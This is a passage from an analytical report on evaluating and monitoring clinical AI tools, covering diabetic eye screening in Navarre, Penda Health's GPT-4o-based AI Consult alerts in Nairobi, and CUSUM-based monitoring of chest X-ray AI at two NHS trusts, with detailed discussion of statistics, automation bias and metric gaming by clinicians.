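Before the tool went live, three ophthalmologists independently graded photographs from 2019, and their majority verdict served as the reference standard. The researchers also had the GPs' decisions for 122 of the patients.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPs without AI | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| AI alone | 93.6% | 91.3% |

Only 30 of these patients needed referral, so the GPs' true sensitivity could plausibly be between 27% and 63%. The GPs were still missing many patients whom the AI would have caught, and following it more often should have helped. There is no matching test of the GPs after deployment. The paper's conclusion that their sensitivity rose is based on what happened to patients later in the pathway, and their specificity with the AI is unknown.

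The GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients in 2022–2023 than in 2018–2019, so ophthalmologists had fewer photographs to review. Yet the share of screened patients whom the ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. This is the best evidence that the GPs were choosing the right patients more often.

The comparison between doctors is weak evidence that the AI affected examination rates. GP 3 agreed with the AI most and had the highest examination rate, but GPs 2 and 3 already used different criteria from GPs 1 and 4 before the tool arrived. A doctor who refers more patients will usually have more of them examined, with or without AI. The extra referrals did lead to more examinations. GP 3 referred about 23 more patients per 100 than GP 1, and about 9 or 10 more were examined. To show that the AI made the difference, the researchers would also need each GP's examination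 rate from before deployment.

Pinto and colleagues also asked an ophthalmologist to grade 328 cases in which a GP had rejected a flag, without seeing the earlier grades. The ophthalmologist agreed with the AI in 306 of them (93%). But these cases came from the 573 rejected flags that a GP had graded as mild retinopathy, so the GP had already seen some disease. The other 1,145 rejected flags from 2020 and 2021, two-thirds of the total, had no such review. If the 93% holds for all the mild cases, the AI was right in at least 31% of the flags the GPs rejected, and possibly many more.

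There is even less evidence about the patients the AI proposed not to refer. GPs accepted 98% of these proposals, and those patients normally never reached an ophthalmologist. The researchers reviewed the cases in which a GP had referred a patient against the AI's advice and found two with moderate disease and none with anything worse, apart from one apparent data error. They count 180 such cases, although their agreement rates imply more than 300. From the review, they argue that the AI could safely do the first level of screening alone. But this depends on the GPs having caught the AI's misses, and they saw its proposal before deciding. Their high agreement may mean that the AI was right, or it may reflect automation bias.

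To guard against this problem, English eye screening has a second grader re-read a random 10% of the image sets that the first grader called normal. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external evidence review, suggests raising that share, at least temporarily, if AI takes over the first reading. Navarre could also check how many patients whom the AI passed one year have serious disease at their next annual appointment.

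Letting the AI screen alone would also have given the ophthalmologists more work, sending them 26.85% of patients, 1.84 times the 14.62% that the GPs referred. The paper's 4.27-fold cut in workload is hypothetical and counts GP and ophthalmologist readings together. Most of the saving would come from GPs no longer reading photographs.

### What else could have changed

The kappa for 2019 was a low point, at least for GP 1, and an unusually low value tends to be followed by a higher one even without an intervention. The UK review lists this among the study's weaknesses, along with disruption from Covid-19, no statistical analysis and no comparison group screened without AI over the same years. The timing helps the researchers' case on agreement, because GP 1's kappa had been falling and began to rise when the tool arrived. The examination rate is harder to interpret.

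It had been falling since 2015, reached 2.58% in 2019 and then jumped to 9.29% in 2021. Some of the early fall is expected in a new programme, which finds the accumulated cases first and removes those patients from later rounds. Some of the jump may have come from poor photographs, since a patient whose retina the camera can't capture may need an in-person examination. If the pandemic delayed appointments, disease would also have had longer to progress before the next screening. These effects could have lasted into 2022 and 2023. The figure also includes patients whom nurses referred directly because of high eye pressure, and the ophthalmologists may have changed their own habits. They could also have been using NaIA-RD's output, since it stores its enhanced images with the original photographs.

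The average age and the proportion of men hardly changed between the two periods, which rules out a large demographic shift but not a change in how severe the patients' diabetes was. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients lost vision, and they say a randomised trial would be needed to find out.

The people who built NaIA-RD also evaluated it. Eight of the paper's ten authors worked for the Government of Navarre, which funded the tool. The team chose which rejected flags to review and which years to compare. They also report results that are awkward for them, including GP 1's continued reluctance to accept flags. Neither the data nor the code is public, so an outside group would have to ask for the records to repeat the analysis with different years.

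## Primary care in Nairobi: tracking how often clinicians leave serious AI alerts unresolved

In 2025 Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, ran an AI tool on the visits of two groups of clinicians in the same weeks, but showed its output to only one group. The Spanish eye programme had no comparison group working without AI over the same years. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tracks how often clinicians left the tool's most serious alerts unresolved, and whether those who saw its output made fewer errors.

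Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and handle the full range of acute and chronic illness. The tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns comments during the visit.

### From an alert to the "left in red" rate

Penda's medical record system calls the language model whenever the clinician finishes one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. The model's comments are free text, which is hard to compare with the clinician's decision, so Penda has the model attach a colour to each one. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and produces a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though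 they don't have to change anything.

In one case, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The model returned red because the stool test had found no parasites, and the clinician removed the drug. A change like this triggers a new check, which is usually yellow or green if the problem is gone. If the clinician had closed the pop-up and kept the prescription, the last check on the medications would have stayed red.

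Penda counts a visit as "left in red" if the last colour in any category is red. The left-in-red rate is the share of all visits that end this way. A visit in which the clinician resolved three of four red alerts counts the same as one in which they resolved none.

Because the denominator is all visits, the rate can fall either because clinicians resolve more alerts or because they trigger fewer. Korom and colleagues therefore also report a "started red" rate, the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red.

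An earlier version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and that some clinicians clicked only for complex or unclear cases. Any acceptance rate for that version would have covered only the cases clinicians chose to ask about, so it could have changed because they started asking about easier ones. The 2025 version removes that problem by checking visits automatically.

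### The rollout, period by period

The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Some clinicians left before the rollout began, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. Those with the tool handled 20,589 of the visits in the study, and those without it handled 18,990.

February was an induction month, with training at the start but no further push to use the tool. On 1 March Penda began what the paper calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers also sent each clinician their "left in red" rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into, and many were surprised by their position.

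| | Start of the rollout | End of the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
| Left in red, without the tool | 35–40% | 40% |
| Started red, with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| Started red, without the tool | 45–50% | 45–50% |

The left-in-red rate seems to have fallen both because clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts and because they resolved a larger share of them. At the start, they left about 37 visits in red for every 45 that started red. By the end, they left 20 for every 35. If they had triggered fewer alerts but resolved the same share, the rate would have ended at about 29%. If they had resolved a larger share but triggered as many, it would have ended at about 26%. These estimates are approximate because a category that starts green can turn red later in the visit.

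The trend also differed between clinicians, which the average doesn't show. At the 10th percentile, the left in red rate fell from 20% to zero. Most others improved considerably too, but at the 90th percentile the rate got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians had generally disengaged. With only a few dozen clinicians, one or two people could account for much of that change.

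### Why the comparison group matters

For clinicians without the tool, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. This let Penda calculate the "left in red" rate for both groups over the same weeks. An outbreak that brought in sicker patients, or a change to the model's instructions that made red alerts rarer, should have shifted the rate in both groups. The rate stayed at about 40% in the shadow group but halved among clinicians with the tool, so the gap must come mostly from what clinicians did once they could see the alerts.

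This comparison needs to be planned before launch, unlike one with old records, because a hospital can't make it if everyone gets the tool on the same day.

The comparison can't show which part of the package worked, because only the group that could see the alerts got the coaching and the rankings. Penda was also fixing technical problems in the same weeks. The two groups' patients were similar in age and insurance cover, but clinics along one main road supplied 43% of visits in the group with the tool and 34% in the other. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side, and one said that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", which would make the measured gap too small.

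Even with shadow mode, the two groups also differ in how often their notes are rechecked. Clinicians who see a red alert edit the note, which triggers another check, while those who see nothing have less reason to edit. A language model may judge a borderline case differently the second time, and only the last colour counts. Some alerts could therefore have cleared by chance, more often in the group that could see them. Running the model twice on a sample of unchanged notes would show how often this happens.

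Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem. During the rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the shadow group. AI Consult had recorded several red alerts, hidden from the clinician, that recommended examining the heart and lungs more closely. Penda's reviewers judged that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. Penda didn't know at the start whether the tool worked, which is the usual justification for a comparison group. But a hospital that records hidden alerts needs to decide in advance who will review them, how soon, and when to end the comparison.

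### Why clinicians left alerts unresolved

In the induction month, clinicians who could see the alerts had only a slightly lower "left in red" rate than those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. Clinicians might not have been seeing the alerts, might not have been reading them, or might have disagreed with them, so staff went to every clinic to observe.

One cause was that responses arrived too late to be useful when many clinicians used the system at once, a problem that tests before launch had not revealed. Penda's engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Red alerts were also not reliably visible early in the induction month. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

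Some clinicians wrote their notes late and entered medications when the patient might already be at the pharmacy, so the alert came after the decision. Penda coached them to document as they went. It had found a similar problem in testing, when it considered running the check only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

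Badly set thresholds also caused trouble. AI Consult's threshold for a red alert is a set of written instructions and examples in the model's prompt, not a number. An early prompt raised red alerts when the patient's history lacked details that clinicians at Penda rarely recorded. The team relaxed it but kept missing vital signs as a reason for red. During the induction month, the team also stopped the tool from asking for tests the clinics didn't have. Changing a sentence in the prompt can therefore change the "left in red" rate as much as a new threshold would in an ordinary tool, so a hospital should log the prompt's version along with the model's.

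Some alerts were wrong. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Overriding that alert would be good care, but the visit would still count as left in red.

The feedback ratings showed little of this. Clinicians rated 12.5% of the responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. Even in the first two weeks, when clinicians were leaving more than a third of visits in red, only about 13% of ratings were a thumbs down.

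### When the rate becomes a target for staff

The left in red rate has a weakness as a measure of care because the model that raises the alert also classifies it as resolved or unresolved, based only on the note. For example, the model may return red because the note of a patient with stomach pain contains no abdominal examination. The alert may then turn green whether the clinician examines the patient and records the findings or types that the abdomen is soft and painless without doing an examination.

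This matters more once managers rank people by the rate, because a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to improve the number itself (Goodhart's law). The typical note grew from about 500 characters to 600 in the group with the tool, and from 400 to 490 in the other group. Longer notes may reflect more careful examinations, more careful typing, or both. The fall in the started red rate is also ambiguous. Korom and colleagues read it as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the AI points them out, but clinicians could also have learned which phrases avoid triggering alerts.

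A ranking also encourages clinicians to accept bad advice, because following a wrong red alert lowers their rate and overriding it does not. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits that used the earlier version of AI Consult. The panel judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful and found that clinicians had fully or partly adopted this advice in 67 cases (58%). When their first notes contained a risk, clinicians removed or reduced it in the final notes in only about 22% of cases.

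The contrast is probably less stark than it looks. In an audit of the 37 most serious responses, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who then changed nothing would seem to have adopted harmful advice. Such cases would also be a problem for the left in red rate, because no alert appears when the model shares the clinician's mistake.

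Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 visits with that version and found no unsafe responses. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of cases, which is one reason to have outsiders do some of the checking.

### What independent physicians thought of the care

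The best evidence that clinicians did more than clear alerts comes from ratings by 108 physicians of a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 for history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

From 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians' scores can also be used to check the alert colours.

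| Last colour in the category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Diagnosis and treatment were worse on average in red visits. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the physicians' judgment, so clinicians who cleared test alerts to improve their ranking may have done little for their patients. A third of the visits that ended green for treatment still contained a treatment error.

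These figures are some evidence against gaming. If the whole 20-point gap in "left in red" visits came from treatment alerts that turned green, the error rates in the table would predict about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, roughly the fall that the physicians found. If clinicians had mostly reworded their notes, the fall should have been smaller than predicted. A more direct test would compare errors in green visits between the two groups, but the published error rates combine them. If clinicians with the tool were rewording their notes to turn alerts green, their green visits would contain more errors than those in the shadow group, and the difference would grow after the rankings began.

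The physicians also read only the notes, so a well-written note could mislead them as well as the model. Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, and that is the category where better care is hardest to tell apart from better paperwork. When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Since they did not know which clinicians had the tool, this disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

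Korom and colleagues also had two newer OpenAI models rate the visits. By GPT-4.1's ratings, clinicians using the tool made 22% fewer treatment errors and 46% fewer history errors, compared with 13% and 32% by the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that Goodhart's law may explain the larger reductions, since clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy a similar model. Yet GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. A hospital that tested an AI grader only by its agreement with physicians would have trusted it and overestimated the tool's benefit.

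The effect of the coaching is less certain. In the induction month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but either reduction could be due to chance. The later reductions were larger, but the uncertainty around both sets of figures is wide enough that chance could also explain the increase for diagnosis and treatment. The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it.

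OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who did the rating. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. OpenAI credits the result to a capable model, a design that fitted clinicians' work, and Penda's active deployment, and says model performance "is no longer the limiting factor". Random assignment and raters who did not know the group assignments limit how far these interests could bias the main comparison. The analysis code is public, but the patient records are not.

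### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, researchers from Kenya and Britain began a trial at all 16 of Penda's clinics to test whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. Three of the researchers were from Penda and had co-written the rollout study. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

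After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. The researchers designed the trial to detect whether the tool halved the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

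The notes were better, as in the rollout. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific actions, such as correct antibiotic use in patients with fever, starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, but the results are still what one would expect if AI Consult had improved the notes more than the care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasizes the better decisions, which the panel judged from those notes.

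The tool may have helped individual patients in ways that a trial of this size can't detect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says it led her to refer an infant with a heart murmur whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The trial recorded only 31 deaths and hospital admissions among the patients it analysed, and the researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients.

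The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The left in red rate has no category for partly followed advice, so it would count each of those cases as resolved or unresolved depending on the colour of the next check. Zero is also the wrong target for this rate because some alerts are bad, and a clinician could reach zero only by never triggering a bad alert or by following the bad ones.

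The trial tested only part of what Penda did in the rollout. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians may have spent less time acting on alerts than they had under coaching. Many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult until a few days earlier, and anything they learned from it would make the groups more alike. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded.

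The rollout also did not show that coaching and ranking helped patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from only about 39% of the patients.

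## Chest X-ray AI at two NHS trusts: testing whether a change in agreement is more than chance

Penda's "left in red" rates came from nearly 40,000 visits, so little of the change could be due to chance. A hospital that follows individual readers has far fewer cases, so an apparent trend may be noise. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried out a monitoring platform at two trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Agreement with chest X-ray AI rose at one trust and stayed flat at the other. One statistical test suggested that the rise was more than chance, but another found no significant change in any single reader.

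### A simulation with eight readers

In a simulation, the researchers ran stored X-rays of adults, 898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2, through two commercial tools that report a range of abnormalities. The platform, FAMOS, monitors the AI's input images, its findings, and how often readers accept those findings. It processes the images inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a shared dashboard.

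Each site had four readers, two for each tool. Over three months, each reader judged 180 X-rays, 18 in each of ten sessions, with the AI's output on the screen. They could accept the output, which meant agreeing with every finding in it, or reject it and choose a reason from a list. Site 1's readers were experienced reporting radiographers who worked in dedicated sessions. Site 2's were senior registrars, doctors in the later years of specialist training, who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work.

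All the readers at a site judged the same 180 X-rays, but in different sessions, so a batch of easy cases was less likely to raise everyone's agreement at once. However, the researchers did not balance the sessions for difficulty.

With 18 cases in a session, one decision moves the agreement rate by almost 6 percentage points. At site 1, a reader's rate in a single session ranged from 44% to 89%. Chance alone could produce this range. A reader who always had a 70% probability of accepting would accept eight or fewer of 18 cases in about 2% of sessions, or roughly once in the 40 sessions the four readers completed.

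### Why the two tests disagree

The first test was a regression that pooled the four readers at each site. It allowed for different starting levels among readers but assumed that the log odds of accepting changed by the same constant amount per session for all four.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log odds per session | −0.010 | 0.074 |
| Standard error | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| p-value | 0.72 | 0.02 |
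| Agreement at the start, from the model | 72% | 70% |
| Agreement at the end, from the model | 70% | 82% |

At site 2, the odds of accepting rose by nearly 8% per session and almost doubled over the study. If the true slope were zero, a slope at least this far from zero would occur only about 2% of the time. But the size of the rise is very uncertain. With agreement starting at 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the slope allows a final rate anywhere from 72% to 89%.

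The second test used a separate chart for each reader. The plotted line started at zero, rose by 0.3 for each acceptance and fell by 0.7 for each rejection, so it would stay near zero for a reader who accepted 70% of cases. Curved limits showed how far the line could plausibly move by chance. None of the four readers' lines at site 2 crossed a limit, although one rose towards the upper limit and another fell. The other two showed no sustained trend.

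The tests can disagree because the regression used 720 decisions and each chart used 180. With a quarter of the data, the standard error of a slope is about twice as large, roughly 0.06, so a slope of 0.074 could easily be chance. The charts also respond slowly to a gradual rise, since the early sessions add almost nothing to the total. A reader who followed the site 2 trend exactly would finish about 11 acceptances above the 70% baseline. At that point, the limits that contain 95% of chance variation would be about 12 acceptances from the baseline, and the three-standard-deviation limits common in quality control would be about 18. So a real rise of this size could easily go undetected in one reader.

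The regression assumed the same slope for every reader, yet one reader became more accepting and another less so. If readers differ in this way, four readers are weak evidence about registrars in general, and the p-value of 0.02 probably overstates the evidence.

The two results are also hard to reconcile numerically. If agreement had risen from 70% to 82%, the four lines together should have ended more than 40 acceptances above the baseline, but one rose, one fell and two stayed roughly level. A baseline of about 76%, the average over all ten sessions, would fit better, because deviations from an average cancel out. The paper gives the baseline as 70% and doesn't explain the mismatch. A hospital can avoid this problem by setting the baseline only from an early period.

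Testing whether the sites differed requires comparing their slopes directly, because a difference in statistical significance does not show that the slopes differ. The slopes differ by 0.084, with a standard error of √(0.029² + 0.031²), or about 0.042. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to 0.167, so the evidence that the sites differed is borderline even before allowing for differences between readers.

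### How a cumulative sum chart works

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts in manufacturing about a century ago (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*). His charts summarise a month or a quarter at a time, so a change shows up only when the period ends. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every case. FAMOS used a CUSUM adjusted for patients' characteristics to check whether the AI had started to report a finding more or less often.

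The method first needs an expected probability, p, that the AI will report the finding in a given patient. Luis and colleagues estimated it from each patient's age and sex, using a model fitted to baseline scans. The user then chooses the change to look for as an odds ratio, R. With R = 2, the chart looks for a doubling of the odds. Each case changes the running total by one of two amounts:

AI reports the finding: ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

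AI does not report it: −ln(1 − p + Rp)

If the total would fall below zero, it is set to zero. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) gives this formula for deaths after surgery, but it works for any yes-or-no result.

Each step compares how likely the result would be under the suspected change with how likely it normally is. If p is 0.2, doubling the odds raises p to 0.33. A positive result then adds ln(0.33/0.2), or 0.51, and a negative one adds ln(0.67/0.8), or −0.18. Here is a run of 12 patients who all have p = 0.2.

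| Case | AI reports the finding | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | No | −0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | No | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| 5 | No | −0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | No | −0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | Yes | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 8 | Yes | +0.51 | 1.02 |
| 9 | No | −0.18 | 0.84 |
| 10 | Yes | +0.51 | 1.35 |
| 11 | Yes | +0.51 | 1.86 |
| 12 | No | −0.18 | 1.68 |

The AI reported the finding in five patients, when two or three would be normal. The alarm limit determines whether a total of 1.68 or a peak of 1.86 is cause for concern. In one of Steiner and Woodall's examples, with a 5% death rate, the limit is 2.9. If nothing has changed, the steps here average about −0.04, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the odds have doubled, the steps average about +0.05, and the total usually takes dozens of cases to reach a limit of about 2.9.

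The less expected a result is, the more it counts, so a positive result adds 0.64 when p is 0.05 but only 0.29 when p is 0.5. If older patients are expected to have more findings, a week with many older patients therefore won't by itself trigger an alarm, provided the model predicts their findings well. A second chart with R = 0.5 is used to detect a fall in the odds.

The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from hiding a later change. The FAMOS charts of readers' agreement had no floor. On such a chart, a reader who accepted 60% of the first 90 cases and 80% of the next 90 would still finish at zero. Steiner and Woodall call this building up credit. In their simulation of surgeons with a 10% death rate, six deaths in a row around the hundredth patient pushed every CUSUM over its limit, but did so for only 32% of charts without a floor.

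Charts without a floor are easier to read because the height of the line is the number of events above or below expectation. Cordier and colleagues therefore plot that line and colour the parts where a CUSUM running in the background has raised an alarm. FAMOS could do the same. With a baseline of 70%, R = 2 corresponds to a rise to 82%, which matches the estimated rise at site 2. Each acceptance would add 0.16 to the CUSUM and each rejection would subtract 0.53.

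### Setting the alarm limit

No simple formula gives the right limit when patients have different probabilities, so statisticians find it by simulation. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes the procedure. A computer generates thousands of artificial histories in which nothing has changed, each as long as the planned monitoring period. It runs the chart on each history and records the highest point. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the limit is the value that only 5% of those peaks exceed. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 histories for each finding, so about 250 of them would have crossed the limit by chance.

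That 5% applies only to the period simulated. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) point out in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* that if monitoring continues indefinitely with the same limit, a false alarm is certain eventually. They add that the average time to a false alarm is misleading, because a few very long runs raise it and more than half of false alarms come earlier than the average. A hospital that simulates three months of scans and then runs the chart for three years should expect far more than a 5% chance of a false alarm.

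Rare findings and small caseloads create the opposite problem. Hubig and colleagues simulated a hospital where seven patients a year are at risk of a complication that normally affects 1.25% of them. The hospital would see no complications in 92% of years at the normal rate and in 84% of years if the odds doubled, so most years would look the same either way. For another rare outcome, the procedure set the chart's limit at zero for low-risk patients in a small hospital, and the chart raised an alarm at every observation.

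A higher limit reduces false alarms but makes detection of real changes slower and less likely. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of several limits on clinical risk models, using 48 simulated shifts for each. Raising the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. Detections fell from 41 to 38, and the average detection delay rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods.

The limit also depends on the patient mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found in more than 100,000 scenarios built on cardiac surgery data that a change in case mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. False alarms tended to increase as the average risk fell. A hospital whose patients change substantially may therefore need new simulations, even if its formula already adjusts for each patient's risk.

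### Four drift signals, but how many charts?

At site 1, the charts raised four alarms. One tool reported a type of diffuse lung opacity more often than expected, and calcification and unfolding of the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, more often than expected. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so either the X-rays or chance must explain the alarms.

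The X-rays could well have changed in ways that the charts didn't account for. The researchers recorded whether each patient was an inpatient, the direction from which the X-ray was taken and the season, but adjusted only for age and sex. Inpatients are generally sicker than outpatients, and X-rays taken from front to back, the usual method for patients who can't stand, make mediastinal structures look larger. The researchers also selected X-rays to fill quotas for categories like these, so the sequence may not have resembled the normal flow of patients.

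Chance is an equally serious possibility. Each finding had one chart for increases and another for decreases, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among K charts would be 1 − 0.95^K, which is 64% for 20 charts and 98% for 80. Luis and colleagues don't say how many charts they ran. If each tool had reported 20 findings, there would have been 80 charts, and chance alone would have produced four false alarms on average. The real number of charts may have been higher. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *New AI chest X-ray software to speed up diagnosis* describes a tool with up to 85 findings. With two charts for each of 85 findings, it would produce eight or nine false alarms on average in each monitoring period.

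The researchers acknowledge that they made no correction for this and that some signals may be chance findings. Even without a correction, a hospital that knows how many charts it ran can compare the number of alarms with the number expected by chance. Hubig and colleagues applied charts with a 5% false-alarm setting to 261 sets of Bavarian hospital results, and 34 raised an alarm. About 13 would be expected by chance alone, so some of the alarms probably reflected real problems, though the count doesn't identify which ones.

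The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted error by the number of charts. With 80 charts, each would need a p-value below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, to raise an alarm. This guards well against false alarms but misses many real changes. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) instead recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of charts. That chart and every chart with a smaller p-value raise an alarm.

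Suppose the four smallest p-values among 80 charts are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0015 and 0.02, and none of the other 76 meets its cut-off. The cut-offs for the first four ranks are about 0.0006, 0.0013, 0.0019 and 0.0025, so the first three charts raise an alarm. The Bonferroni correction would keep only the first alarm. FAMOS could get the p-values from its existing simulations by calculating the share of artificial histories that peaked at least as high as the real one.

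Both corrections suit a single analysis at a fixed time, but staff may check a dashboard every day and act on the first alarm. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show that if nothing has changed and staff stop at the first alarm, every change flagged at that moment is false, even if the alarm came after 10,000 observations. They propose limiting the expected share of flagged changes that are false, relative to the expected length of monitoring. A hospital that would tolerate an expected false share of 10% over an average of 1,000 observations would set the limit at 0.0001 per observation.

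The problem grows when a regulator monitors many hospitals, because each hospital adds comparisons and so does each repeated test over time. Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) used false discovery rates when monitoring deaths at 169 NHS hospital trusts in *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*.

### The check on image quality

FAMOS also looks for unusual images. At site 1, a Microsoft model converted each X-ray into a long list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 27 while keeping 88% of the variation. They then measured how far each image lay from the average and flagged 78 of the 898 as outliers. According to the paper, 90% of these had quality issues, mostly poor positioning, followed by implants or medical devices and image artefacts.

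The number of outliers is weak evidence about image quality, because the method largely determined it in advance. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the distance that 90% of images fall within, so almost 10% of any similar collection would exceed it, whatever their quality. They also don't report how many of the other 820 images had the same issues, so we can't tell whether the 90% found among the outliers is unusually high. One of those issues, the presence of an implant, isn't a fault that a radiographer can correct.

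To detect a change, a hospital would have to set the threshold using images from a reference period and then track the percentage of later images that exceed it. A rise from 9% to 20% in the month after a scanner was replaced would suggest a change. If the hospital recalculated the threshold each month, it would flag just under 10% of images every time and miss the change.

### What the rise in agreement could mean

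If agreement at site 2 did rise, learning and automation bias are both possible explanations, as they were for the embolism scans. The registrars may also have accepted more outputs because they were busy or tired, since rejecting one required an extra step and accepting a wrong one would not harm any patient. The clinicians at the two sites differed in profession, experience and working conditions, so comparing the sites can't show which of these mattered.

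Luis and colleagues say that the trend should prompt investigation and isn't direct evidence of automation bias. But one of them, Haris Shuaib, writes in *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology*, Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's article about the pilot, that one site "showed higher automation bias". Shuaib is chief executive of Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS. A description on the British government's website, *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, also presents rising agreement as a sign of automation bias. The data don't support that reading without evidence that the readers were accepting more wrong outputs.

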